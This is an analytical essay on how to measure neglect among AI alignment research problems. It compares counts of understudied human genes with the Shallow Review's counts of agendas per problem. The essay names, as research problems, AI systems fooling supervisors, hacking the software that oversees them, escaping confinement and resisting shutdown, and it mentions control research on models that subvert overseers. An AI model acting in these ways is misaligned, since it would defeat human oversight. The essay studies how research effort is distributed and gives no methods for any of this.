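# Measuring neglect among AI alignment research problems when no complete list of problems exists

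## What a measure of neglect has to contain

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, describes the aim as systems that follow human goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours", and considers today's training methods likely insufficient for more powerful systems. Its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, pays for alignment research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, also employ alignment researchers.

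Funders of alignment research, and researchers choosing what to study, have reason to ask which parts of the field get too little work. Several groups have tried to answer by counting papers, counting staff or polling experts. Biomedical researchers who ask the same question about genes can compare their papers against a nearly fixed list of human protein-coding genes. Alignment researchers have no complete list of their unsolved problems, and this affects almost everything they can learn from a count.

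### Problems, agendas and methods

An alignment problem is an unsolved question about making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One example is scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system when they cannot check its outputs themselves.

A method is a proposed technique for solving a problem. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a classification by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists several methods under scalable oversight. Two of them are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. A hundred papers on debate would therefore all be about one possible solution to one problem.

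A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers or groups and has shared methods or aims. Some agendas are tightly organised and others hardly at all, and they do not match problems one to one. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, uses 13 problems from a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. For each problem, it gives the number of agendas that, in the reviewers' best guess, would make a difference to that problem if they succeeded. Those numbers add up to 128, but the review's *Methodology* page gives a total of about 70 agendas, so the average agenda bears on nearly two of the problems. Anyone who uses counts of agendas to measure the work on each problem therefore has to decide how to divide each agenda's work among problems.

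### Effort share and coverage

Suppose that someone has made that decision and can assign every piece of work to a problem. The amount assigned to a problem, in papers, staff or money, is its effort count. Two different quantities follow from effort counts, and discussions of neglect often run them together:

- Effort share of a problem = work on that problem ÷ all work counted.
- Coverage at level *k* = number of problems with at least *k* units of work ÷ number of all problems.

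An invented field shows the difference. It has ten problems and 100 papers, and each paper deals with exactly one problem.

| Problem | Papers | Effort share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% |
| B | 20 | 20% |
| C | 12 | 12% |
| D | 10 | 10% |
| E | 8 | 8% |
| F | 5 | 5% |
| G | 3 | 3% |
| H | 2 | 2% |
| I | 0 | 0% |
| J | 0 | 0% |

Eight of the ten problems have at least one paper, so coverage at *k* = 1 is 80%. Six have at least five papers, so coverage at *k* = 5 is 60%.

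Without the list, a reader who sorts the 100 papers by subject will find problems A to H, with the same effort shares as before, and will have no reason to suspect that I and J exist. Measured coverage at *k* = 1 will be 8 out of 8, or 100%. It would be 100% for any field, because a problem is counted only if it has a paper. At *k* = 5, measured coverage rises from 60% to 75%, which looks more like a finding but is just as wrong. If the field had five more problems that nobody had studied, true coverage at *k* = 1 would be 8 out of 15, about 53%, but the papers would be the same.

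Effort share depends less on having a complete list, since problems nobody works on add nothing to the total. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which papers count as alignment research, and "alignment" has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, and the worry is a future system too capable for people to control.

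Work to stop language models from stating falsehoods (hallucinations) is alignment research under the task-reliability meaning. Jha and colleagues point out that someone concerned with takeover may object to the same work because it makes AI systems more competent. If the invented field had another 100 papers on hallucination and a compiler included them, every effort share in the table would halve, although nobody had done any less work on the ten problems. A published effort share therefore means little unless the reader knows what the compiler included in the total.

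### What a problem list is for

A complete problem list would do three jobs: it would make zeros visible, fix the size of the unit and allow comparison between years.

A count of the work on each problem can show a zero only if someone wrote the problem down before looking for the work. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda does this on a small scale under the heading "New questions where we are not aware of prior work". One entry is a test of how well reward models (models that score the outputs of other models) can judge research advice. A search of published papers would not have found that question. The davidad list also yields a zero, because the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists no agenda for the problem that plans good enough to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

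That second zero may be false, meaning that relevant work exists but does not appear because of the search or the categories. Research on scalable oversight concerns outputs that people cannot directly evaluate, which include plans too complex to verify. The same review lists 26 agendas under the neighbouring problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and some of them may well bear on incomprehensible plans too. A person therefore still has to check the zeros that a list reveals.

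The size of the unit matters because a broad problem collects more papers than a narrow one. Splitting problem A into four problems of ten papers each raises coverage at *k* = 1 from 8 out of 10 to 11 out of 13 without any new research. Lists that grow out of their authors' own work tend to divide some areas more finely than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes some subfields in more detail than others and warns that this does not indicate importance, since much of the difference comes from what its writers and their collaborators have worked on so far. Treating each entry as one problem would therefore partly measure the writers' interests as well as the field.

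Comparing neglect between years requires categories that stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) grouped technical safety research into four areas, up from three in the 2025 edition. The organisers gave societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for and withstand AI failures and misuse, its own area because incidents had grown. Anyone who sorted each year's papers by that year's scheme would find work in the new area in 2026 but have no earlier figure to compare it with. The *Shallow Review* has the same problem, since its *Methodology* page describes its categories as specific to 2025. The review holds about 800 links, compared with about 300 the year before. Its compilers say that they looked harder and that the field grew, but the totals don't show how much of the rise came from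 each.

### From a low count to neglect

A problem is neglected when it gets less work than its importance and tractability justify. So a low count alone does not show that a problem is neglected, even if the list of problems is complete and the counts are accurate. The usual way to make this precise is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

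*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out a numerical version. Scale, or importance, is how much good solving the problem would do. Solvability, or tractability, is how much of the problem people could expect to solve by doubling the resources going into it. Neglectedness is how few resources already go into it. This is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. In a 2016 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University, called "neglectedness" ambiguous because people sometimes use it to mean that an area deserves more resources. He preferred "uncrowdedness" for saying only that few people work on something.

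His version splits the value of a little extra work into three factors. Write *V* for value, *S* for the fraction of the problem solved and *R* for the work already done. Then

d*V*/d*R* = (d*V*/d*S*) × (d*S* ÷ d*R*/*R*) × (1/*R*).

The three factors are importance, which is the value of solving a little more of the problem; tractability, which is the progress that a given proportional increase in work would bring; and uncrowdedness. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low score on any one makes the product low, so a problem can receive very little effort without being neglected. Cotton-Barratt would not spend an hour helping a bee, though nobody else is helping it and the job would be easy, because so little is at stake. He also does not recommend working on perpetual motion machines, which would be wonderful if they worked and which hardly anyone works on, because more work would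 bring almost no progress.

The factor 1/*R* is where diminishing returns come in. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later work achieves less. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of work brings the same benefit, importance and tractability combine into a single constant *a* for each problem, and one more unit of work is worth *a*/*R*. Work is then well distributed when *a*/*R* is equal for all problems, since otherwise moving a researcher from one problem to another would do some good. It follows that

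justified effort share of a problem = its *a* ÷ the sum of *a* over all problems.

Neglect is the amount by which a problem's actual share falls short of its justified share. Suppose that problem A in the invented field accounts for half of the summed *a*, and problem H for one hundredth. Then A's justified share is 50 papers and it has 40, while H's is one paper and it has two. A is therefore neglected even though it has the most papers in the table, and H is not, despite having among the fewest. This measure also depends on a complete list, because the sum includes every problem, studied or not. If problems I and J together account for a tenth of the total and the list's compiler doesn't know of them, the justified shares of the other eight will each come out a ninth too high.

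Cotton-Barratt gave a theoretical argument for the logarithmic rule in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument assumes a field of many separate problems whose difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between difficulty and benefit and no single discovery that dwarfs the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold step in difficulty takes about ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit, so the field as a whole has logarithmic returns.

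Cotton-Barratt also tried a less favourable case, in which people spread their effort equally over 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 200 to 1,000 units of work, the value of one more unit fell to about a quarter, where the rule predicts a fifth. From 1,000 to 2,000 units, it fell to about 70%, where the rule predicts half. The rule is a fair approximation in the middle of a field's life, but he warns that it can fail near the beginning or the end.

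A problem with no papers is at the very beginning, where *R* is zero and *a*/*R*, read literally, is infinite. Any untouched problem, including the bee's, would then outrank every problem that someone has worked on. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million is going towards any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, since even obscure problems usually attract some group. The figure suits global causes better than single research questions, but the same caution applies to both.

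80,000 Hours gives two more reasons to be cautious about a low count. First, a low count is a good sign only if others avoid the problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. Researchers who avoid a problem because they see no way to make progress on it may be right. Second, research can help with a problem without being aimed at it. Few people work directly on preventing ageing, yet biomedical research in general has probably produced most of the progress on it. Machine learning research that nobody labels as alignment could similarly help with an alignment problem, but a count of alignment papers would not include it.

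The values of *a* must also be estimated. Where data on past projects exist, one can skip the framework and estimate directly what more money would achieve. 80,000 Hours considers this extremely hard for original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take. It says solvability is typically the hardest factor to score, and for problems that need new techniques it relies on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

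A full measure of neglect would therefore need a list of problems, a count of the effort spent on each one, and some estimate of importance and tractability. The groups that have measured alignment research had to start without the list, so each used something else in its place.

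## How biomedicine counts neglected genes

Biomedical researchers start with a list of genes, while alignment researchers have no complete list of problems. A protein-coding gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making one or more versions of a protein. The June 2026 release of GENCODE, a project that catalogues human and mouse genes, lists 19,442 human protein-coding genes. This count excludes 665 readthrough genes, which join two neighbouring genes into one.

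### Four levels of knowledge

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, launched a programme called Illuminating the Druggable Genome in 2014. Its purpose was to encourage work on little-studied proteins that drugs might be able to act on. The programme's researchers sort human proteins into four "target development levels", according to how much scientists have learned about them. Oprea, Bologa and colleagues (2018), in *Unexplored therapeutic opportunities in the human genome*, define the levels as follows:

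- Tclin (clinical): at least one approved drug works by acting on the protein.
- Tchem (chemical): no approved drug works this way, but at least one small molecule binds the protein strongly. It must do so at a concentration of at most 30 nanomolar for kinases, 100 nanomolar for G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs) and nuclear receptors, 10 micromolar for ion channels, and 1 micromolar for all other proteins.
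- Tbio (biological): the protein does not qualify for Tclin or Tchem, but it has a confirmed link to an inherited disease, or an entry for a specific function in the Gene Ontology database that rests on an experiment, or it passes the test described below.
- Tdark: all remaining proteins.

The four families named under Tchem are among those that drug developers have targeted most successfully. Oprea and colleagues set each family's potency cut-off so that about 90% of the measured potencies of its known drugs would pass.

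The remaining test for Tbio has three parts, and a protein must pass at least two of them:

- a publication score above 5;
- three or more notes on the gene's function in a US government database (Gene RIFs);
- 50 or more commercial antibodies, which laboratories use to detect a protein.

The publication score counts a gene's mentions in the abstracts of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and splits the credit when an abstract mentions several genes. A protein is Tdark if it passes at most one part and doesn't otherwise qualify for a higher level. The boundary varies slightly between papers. *Shedding light on the dark genome*, a 2023 cancer study, counts three notes towards Tdark, whereas Oprea and colleagues count them towards Tbio.

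For example, *Proteomic Signatures of Noise‐Induced Hearing Loss in the Mouse Cochlea*, a 2026 study, places the protein PRRC1 in Tdark. This means that no approved drug works through it, no known molecule binds it at 1 micromolar or less, and it has neither a confirmed inherited disease nor an experimentally supported function in the databases. It also fails at least two parts of the last test. If, for illustration, it had a publication score of 4, two notes and 80 antibodies, it would pass only the antibody part. One more note would then move it to Tbio, even if the note merely summarised an old paper. The same study places another protein, CTSD, in Tchem. A strong binder is enough for that level, regardless of how many papers there are on CTSD.

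Oprea and colleagues published a full count for 20,120 proteins. The rows below single out the three families on which the programme later concentrated.

| Proteins | All | Tclin | Tchem | Tbio | Tdark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinases | 634 | 50 | 390 | 163 | 31 |
| Ion channels | 355 | 126 | 44 | 150 | 35 |
| GPCRs, without smell receptors | 406 | 96 | 113 | 145 | 52 |
| All others | 18,725 | 329 | 855 | 10,628 | 6,913 |
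| Total | 20,120 | 601 | 1,402 | 11,086 | 7,031 |

About 35% of the proteins were Tdark. *TCRD and Pharos 2021* (Sheils, Mathias and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share had fallen to about 31% by 2020, while Tclin had grown to 659 proteins and Tchem to 1,607. *Curation of causal interactions mediated by genes associated with autism* (2023) counts 5,932 Tdark proteins, or about 29%. If coverage means the share of proteins above Tdark, it rose from 65% to about 71% in roughly five years.

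Sheils and colleagues interpret the fall in Tdark as a sign of growing knowledge, but some of it may have other causes, because the programme recalculates the levels whenever its source databases change. A protein can leave Tdark when a curator adds findings that were already published or when companies start selling more antibodies. Leaving Tdark also requires little evidence, since a single experimentally supported entry in the Gene Ontology is enough. Oprea and colleagues consider Tbio proteins understudied too, and the two levels together held 90% of all proteins in 2018. Still, the levels follow research activity. Tdark proteins appeared least often in NIH grants and in patents, which the researchers had not used to set the thresholds.

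### Why the same genes get most of the papers

In 2011, the biochemist Aled Edwards and colleagues published "Too many roads not taken", a comment in *Nature*. BioWorld, a trade news outlet, reported the comment's main figure, which was that over 75% of research on human proteins still went to the 10% that scientists knew before mapping the genome in 2000.

Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) explain this measurement in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, a longer companion paper that Edwards co-wrote. They counted publications on each of the human protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and ranked them by popularity as of 2002, the year a paper charting the whole family of 518 came out. The top 50 in that ranking, about a tenth of the family, had 84% of the publications up to 2002, 77% of those from 2003 to 2008 and 74% of those in 2009.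 The bottom 300 had 5% in 2009.

Keeping the 2002 ranking was important because, if Isserlin and colleagues had picked a new top 50 for each period, a high share could have gone to different kinases each time. With the ranking fixed, the figures show that researchers mostly kept studying the kinases that were popular in 2002, though slightly less over time. The main exceptions were BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, which had few publications in 2002 and many in 2009, by which time geneticists had linked all three to disease.

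To see what else might attract researchers, Isserlin and colleagues looked at the 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Scientists found about 30 of them in the mid-1990s without knowing what they did. Drug companies then tried, with mixed success, to make a chemical probe for each one, meaning a molecule that activates or blocks a particular protein so that experimenters can see what changes. By 2009, good probes were freely available for all of the 19 most-studied receptors, but for only two of the other 29.

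Isserlin and colleagues concede that they cannot separate cause from correlation, because companies may have had more success with receptors that were easier to study anyway. But the companies had tried all the receptors, not just the popular ones, and publications on a receptor tended to rise after its probe came out. This makes it more plausible that the probes attracted researchers than the reverse. Isserlin and colleagues also blame grant reviewers, who expect preliminary results and a clear link to existing knowledge. Both are hard to supply for a protein that nobody has studied.

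In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined how far genes' own properties explain the attention they receive. They accurately predicted how many publications a human gene had, when the first one appeared and how much NIH money went to it, using a small set of the gene's chemical, physical and biological properties and what scientists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms. This does not show that the attention was deserved, because a property that made a protein easy to study decades ago may have little to do with the protein's importance.

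Some genes may have few publications for good biological reasons. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-published genes with a random sample from below rank 10,000. Genes in the lower sample were less active (a median of 5.5 units against 21.1) and more often active in only a few tissues. Since humans and macaques diverged, they had also accumulated more changes that alter their proteins, relative to changes that don't (a median ratio of 0.13 against 0.08). A higher ratio suggests the body tolerates changes in a protein better, but both ratios are far below 1, which means natural selection has removed most protein-altering changes in both groups. The lower sample included only genes with at least ten publications, so the comparison leaves out the least-studied genes.

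### Where little-studied genes drop out

Modern experiments can test most genes at once, so researchers regularly get results on genes that nobody chose to study. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, used such experiments to find out at which stage understudied genes drop out of research. These genes might rarely produce a result, experimenters might leave them out when writing up their results, or later researchers might not follow them up.

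Richardson and colleagues collected 909 studies of four kinds. For each study, they compared the "hits" (genes with a statistically significant result) to the genes the authors named in the title or abstract. The 148 studies of gene activity had 18,295 different hits, and their authors named 161 of them. As a group, the hits had received about as much earlier research as protein-coding genes in general, but the 161 were far better studied. The 1,678 papers that cited these studies named 692 of the hits, again mostly well-known genes. In 15 studies that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable genes across the genome, the authors named 18 of 9,268 hits.

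So understudied genes are lost mainly between the experiment and the abstract. The raw numbers overstate this loss, since no abstract has room for thousands of genes. Being a hit is also weak evidence that a gene matters, because over nine in ten protein-coding genes were a hit in at least one of the gene-activity studies. But when Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen gene per title and abstract, the preference for well-studied genes remained. Studies that look for links between common genetic variants and traits were a partial exception. Their typical hit was already better studied than 75% of genes, so some of the narrowing happened before anyone wrote an abstract.

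Of 45 factors previously proposed as explanations, 33 were associated with a gene being named in at least one kind of study. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether Addgene, a supplier of research materials, stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for the gene. Among the other factors, the most informative was the number of existing papers on the gene. The plasmid result fits the findings on chemical probes, although laboratories also make materials for genes they already study.

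Researchers seem to have little reason to avoid less-studied genes for fear of being ignored. Since 2001, papers on these genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. For papers reporting large-scale experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant effect on citations from naming less-studied genes, so researchers had little to gain or lose by naming them.

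### From a count to a funding rule

NIH also used the counts to decide which proteins researchers could get certain grants to study. NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied G Protein-Coupled Receptors, Ion Channels, and Protein Kinases*, a call for applications from April 2022, names 313 eligible proteins: 134 kinases, 63 ion channels and 116 GPCRs. Each met at least two of three criteria:

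- a publication score below 50;
- little or no NIH funding;
- materials from the programme for studying the protein's role in disease.

Each grant provided up to $100,000 in direct costs for one year, and NIH planned to award 10 to 12. It would not accept applications if most of the proposed work was on proteins not on the list.

This list differs a good deal from Tdark. Its publication limit is ten times as high, so many Tbio and Tchem proteins could qualify. But the three families contained only 118 Tdark proteins in the 2018 count. The other 6,913, or 98% of Tdark, belonged to families that were not eligible. NIH chose the three families because its Common Fund, which ran the programme, wanted little-studied genes similar to those for which many drugs already exist. The list therefore combined low publication counts with a judgement about tractability. Applicants also had to explain why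 they had chosen their protein, which left reviewers to judge its importance case by case.

NIH revised the list as the programme went on. The kinase CDK16 appears in the June 2019 version of NIH Common Fund's *Understudied Proteins* but not in the 2022 call. LRRK1 appears in both, although its relative LRRK2 was one of the three kinases whose publication counts had risen sharply by 2009.

A later call, NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases* (2024), runs until November 2027. It covers more families, including transporters and many other enzymes, but each protein must have a known association with a rare disease, so the list includes a rough test of importance. Applicants do not need preliminary data, which removes one of the obstacles Isserlin and colleagues described.

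### How complete the list is

The number of protein-coding genes still changes. GENCODE counted 20,447 in its release 15, about 1,000 more than today, though part of the difference may come from how it treated readthrough genes. Catalogues also disagree. *Will the chemical probes please stand up?*, a 2021 paper, gives 20,395 human proteins in the database UniProt, but only 19,205 with an entry from the committee that assigns official gene names. These differences are minor for a measure of coverage. The 5,932 Tdark proteins would be 29% of the longer list and at most 31% of the shorter one.

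Proteins missing from every list could matter more. Cells also translate stretches of RNA outside the recognised protein-coding sequences, often into very small proteins. GENCODE now annotates these stretches separately, using Ribo-seq, a method that detects which RNA a cell is translating. Translation alone does not show that the product has a function. But if 1,000 of these products turned out to be functional proteins that nobody had studied, the share of proteins above Tdark would fall by about three percentage points.

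The count of protein-coding genes is also unusually stable compared with counts of other parts of the genome. GENCODE's list of long non-coding RNA genes, which produce RNA but no protein, grew from 13,249 in release 15 to 35,885 in release 50. The share of these genes covered by a fixed set of papers would therefore fall by more than 60% between the two releases.

A more serious limit is that a list of genes doesn't list the questions about each gene. Most protein-coding genes give rise to more than one protein, and release 50 has 172,117 distinct protein sequences. A paper on any one of a gene's proteins counts toward the gene's total, as does a paper on its role in any one disease. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the genes an NIH initiative had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on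 the disease. A count of all papers on each gene could easily miss this, because a gene can have a large literature on cancer and none on Alzheimer's.

One could instead try to list pairs of genes and diseases. NIH estimates that there are about 10,000 rare diseases, which alone would give over 190 million pairs. Almost all of these would be pointless to study, and nobody has catalogued the rest. Even a full list of pairs would leave out questions about how proteins work together or what they do in healthy cells.

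This limit matters most for well-studied genes. Isserlin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can always find important questions about them. Their case for spreading research more widely assumes that another paper on a popular kinase such as p38 adds less to the understanding of human health than the first studies of an unknown one. A count of papers cannot confirm this assumption of diminishing returns.

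The difference between genes and questions matters less at the bottom of the ranking, because hardly any question about those genes has an answer. Researchers can also use the list to test whether genes with low counts are worth studying. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, built the Unknome database, which ranks proteins by how little scientists know about them. They picked 260 unknown genes that humans share with fruit flies and reduced the activity of each in flies. For some genes, this killed the flies. Tests on the rest found genes that affect fertility, development, movement, the disposal of faulty proteins and resistance to stress. The choice of genes favoured such results, since genes that both species have kept for so long are likely to do something useful. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the evolutionarily younger genes that Eswaran and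 colleagues found to be common among the little-studied.

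## The Shallow Review: a yearly list of research agendas

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, published in December 2025, is the third in a yearly series. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced it with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Arb gathered a year of papers and posts, sorted them into research agendas, and then guessed which alignment problems each agenda might help with. Researchers who study neglected genes work in the opposite order, starting with a list of genes and then looking for the papers on each one.

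The Shallow Review is meant to help people look up current work and to show new researchers some of their options, not to measure neglect. Its compilers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of its subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. But it counts the outputs for each agenda and the agendas for each problem, and readers looking for gaps will naturally turn to those counts.

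### From 3,000 links to about 70 agendas

The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. According to its *Methodology* page, the compilers collected:

- all papers on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract;
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers;
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all posts about AI on LessWrong, two websites where many alignment researchers publish;
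- links from other people's reading lists, conference pages and Twitter.

The search favours people who describe their work as AI safety or whom the compilers already know. A paper on how reward models fail might use none of the three search phrases, and the compilers would then find it only if they already followed its author or someone else had linked to it. A search for papers about a gene is usually more reliable, because biologists have to name the gene they are writing about.

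The compilers found about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to collect more, for a total of about 3,300 candidates. A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and provisionally assigned each of the others to a research agenda. This step systematically missed some relevant work, so the compilers kept the filter cautious about discarding links, manually reviewed everything that passed, and reclassified the papers. They also added many links by hand. They would see a wrongly discarded paper only if they came across it another way.

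*Methodology* gives two counts of the links included in the review, about 700 of more than 2,000 collected and about 800 of more than 3,000. By either count, the compilers kept roughly a quarter to a third of what they found.

The compilers then divided about 70 agendas among themselves, splitting and merging entries as they worked. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the compilers asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts closest to their expertise. Specialists are more likely to notice a missing paper in their own area than a missing agenda in another.

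Many of the Shallow Review's omissions are deliberate. Its scope is technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. That excludes policy, strategy, misuse, society's resilience to AI failures, AI rights, standards, legislation, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. The boundary is not strict. The listed exclusions also include general tests of AI capabilities, but the review has an entry for capability evaluations with 34 outputs, and another for tests of whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

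The compilers tried to include early-stage research, but concede that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. This seriously limits the list as a measure of neglect, because a problem that nobody yet knows how to turn into a paper will have a low count whether ten people are thinking about it or none. The compilers also used only public information, so unpublished work at frontier laboratories does not appear.

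### What an output count includes

Each entry has a list headed "Some outputs" and gives the number of outputs, which varies widely. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see how they fail, has 57. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, has 44. Two entries have only two outputs each: training language models to explain their own internal workings, and Scientist AI, a plan led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a powerful AI system that models the world without pursuing goals in it.

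The website calls these outputs "papers", as on the Shallow Review's page about tests of AI systems, *Evals* (2025), but many of them are not papers. Control is research on getting useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers, and its 22 outputs include a software library and the announcement of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Another agenda's list includes an entire category of LessWrong posts as one output. The numbers are therefore closer to counts of selected links than of papers.

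Small counts are especially sensitive to mistakes. One of the two outputs for Scientist AI is a paper on the "hidden pitfalls of AI scientist systems". Judging by its title, it is about software that automates scientific research, which is not what Bengio proposes. Removing it would halve the count for Scientist AI, whereas removing one misplaced paper from the 57 on red-teaming would barely change that count.

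The lists also overlap. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper on why training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave more generally, appears under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing (the study of how further training changes a model). Adding up the lists to get a total for the field would count this paper four times, so a proper effort share would need a total without repeats.

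Soon after publication, a commenter reported a worse kind of error in the entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas. The commenter, writing as one of the people behind the work, said that the links to its three outputs were correct but the titles did not belong to any real papers. The entry also listed a critique that did not exist, with a placeholder where the web address should have been. The commenter suspected that a language model had caused the errors and could not tell how many other entries had the same fault. The compilers had used language models for one simple task at a time and said they had reviewed the results closely.

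They have since put in real titles and removed the critique, and the count for AE Studio stayed at three. Some details are still wrong. For example, one paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) appears in two entries, with a different list of authors in each. Mistakes like this make the review less reliable as a bibliography but have little effect on its numbers.

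A missing entry does more harm. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI systems could have something similar. The 2023 edition listed his work, but the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) omitted it when first published. He pointed this out in a comment, and the compilers restored the entry with an estimated staff of one. Until then, anyone comparing the two editions would have seen his agenda disappear, although he was still working on it. Agendas with only one or two researchers are the most vulnerable to this kind of false zero.

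### Thirteen problems from one person's list

The compilers matched their agendas to 13 problems from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), published in 2023. Dalrymple wanted a more permanent home for a tweet that he sometimes referred back to. He also used the list to explain how his own research plan, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem, rather than to survey the field.

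The Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each of Dalrymple's 13 problems. The numbers on the left of the table are his. In the table, an assignment is one pairing of an agenda with a problem, and a superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people.

| No. | Problem | Agendas | Share of assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 | 23% |
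| 7 | A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 | 20% |
| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 19% |
| 8 | A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 | 10% |
| 5 | AI systems with different final goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 | 6% |
| 12 | A superintelligence confined to a closed system might escape | 8 | 6% |
| 2 | An AI system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 | 5% |
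| 13 | Plans to prevent an AI catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 | 3% |
| 9 | People could not take part as equals if superintelligences negotiated over values | 3 | 2% |
| 10 | AI systems with humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 | 2% |
| 11 | Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | Preventing an AI catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 | 1% |
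| 6 | Plans that would prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex to understand | 0 | 0% |
| | Total | 128 | |

The top three problems have 79 of the 128 assignments (29, 26 and 24), or 62%. The bottom six have 14 in total, or 11%. Much of this pattern could come from the list and how the compilers used it, rather than from the field concentrating on a few problems and neglecting the rest.

Some of Dalrymple's problems are much broader than others. A large part of machine learning research bears on whether goals carry over to new situations, while hardly any bears on negotiations between superintelligences. The list also has no item for interactions among many AI systems. The compilers had several agendas on that subject and assigned two of them to three problems that already have high counts: goals that fail to carry over, supervisors who are fooled, and supervising software that is hacked.

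The counts also depend on how the compilers divided the agendas. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" are separate entries that list the same two problems, the same staff estimate and the same ten names. Merging them would lower each of the two highest counts in the table by one. Red-teaming has more outputs than those two entries combined, but because it is a single agenda, it can add at most one to any problem's count.

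Some large agendas, including control and iterative alignment, have no problem listed. Iterative alignment is the adjustment of models through further training, and the compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on it "in some sense". According to the 2024 edition, iterative alignment has no problem listed because the research implicitly challenges the whole framing of the list. That edition listed the escape of a confined superintelligence as the problem for control. If the compilers had kept this assignment in 2025, the count for that problem would be nine instead of eight.

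Several of the lowest counts follow from the scope of the review. Dalrymple proposes worldwide limits on computing power, and the infrastructure to monitor them, to address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. He also puts deliberate misuse of a superintelligence under this problem. He calls for governance and international negotiation to address the need for dangerous capabilities. The compilers excluded policy and misuse, so they could not have counted most of the work Dalrymple had in mind. In the 2024 edition they warned that these two problems, along with fairness, appear "only scarcely with large error bars". The warning does not appear next to the 2025 counts.

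### The problem with no agendas

The 2024 edition also explains that the problem of incomprehensibly complex plans does not appear because it is largely outside the review's scope. The 2025 website shows only "0 agendas" for it. A reader who saw only the later page could easily conclude that nobody works on the problem, but the zero means only that the compilers did not think any of the agendas they listed would help with it.

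Dalrymple's own post is a reason to doubt even that judgement. He proposes that people check a formal description of the world and a specification of what a complex plan must achieve or avoid, both in a language they can understand. An AI system would then look for a plan and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a separate program, which people had already verified, would check the proof. Nobody would need to check or understand the plan itself. Dalrymple thinks this could work because requirements are generally far simpler than engineering blueprints.

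The *Shallow Review* includes this line of research under "Guaranteed-Safe AI". That entry names Dalrymple among the researchers, refers readers to Safeguarded AI, lists five outputs, and assigns the agenda to five of the 13 problems. Those problems do not include complex plans, but by Dalrymple's account they should, which would raise the number of agendas assigned to that problem from zero to at least one.

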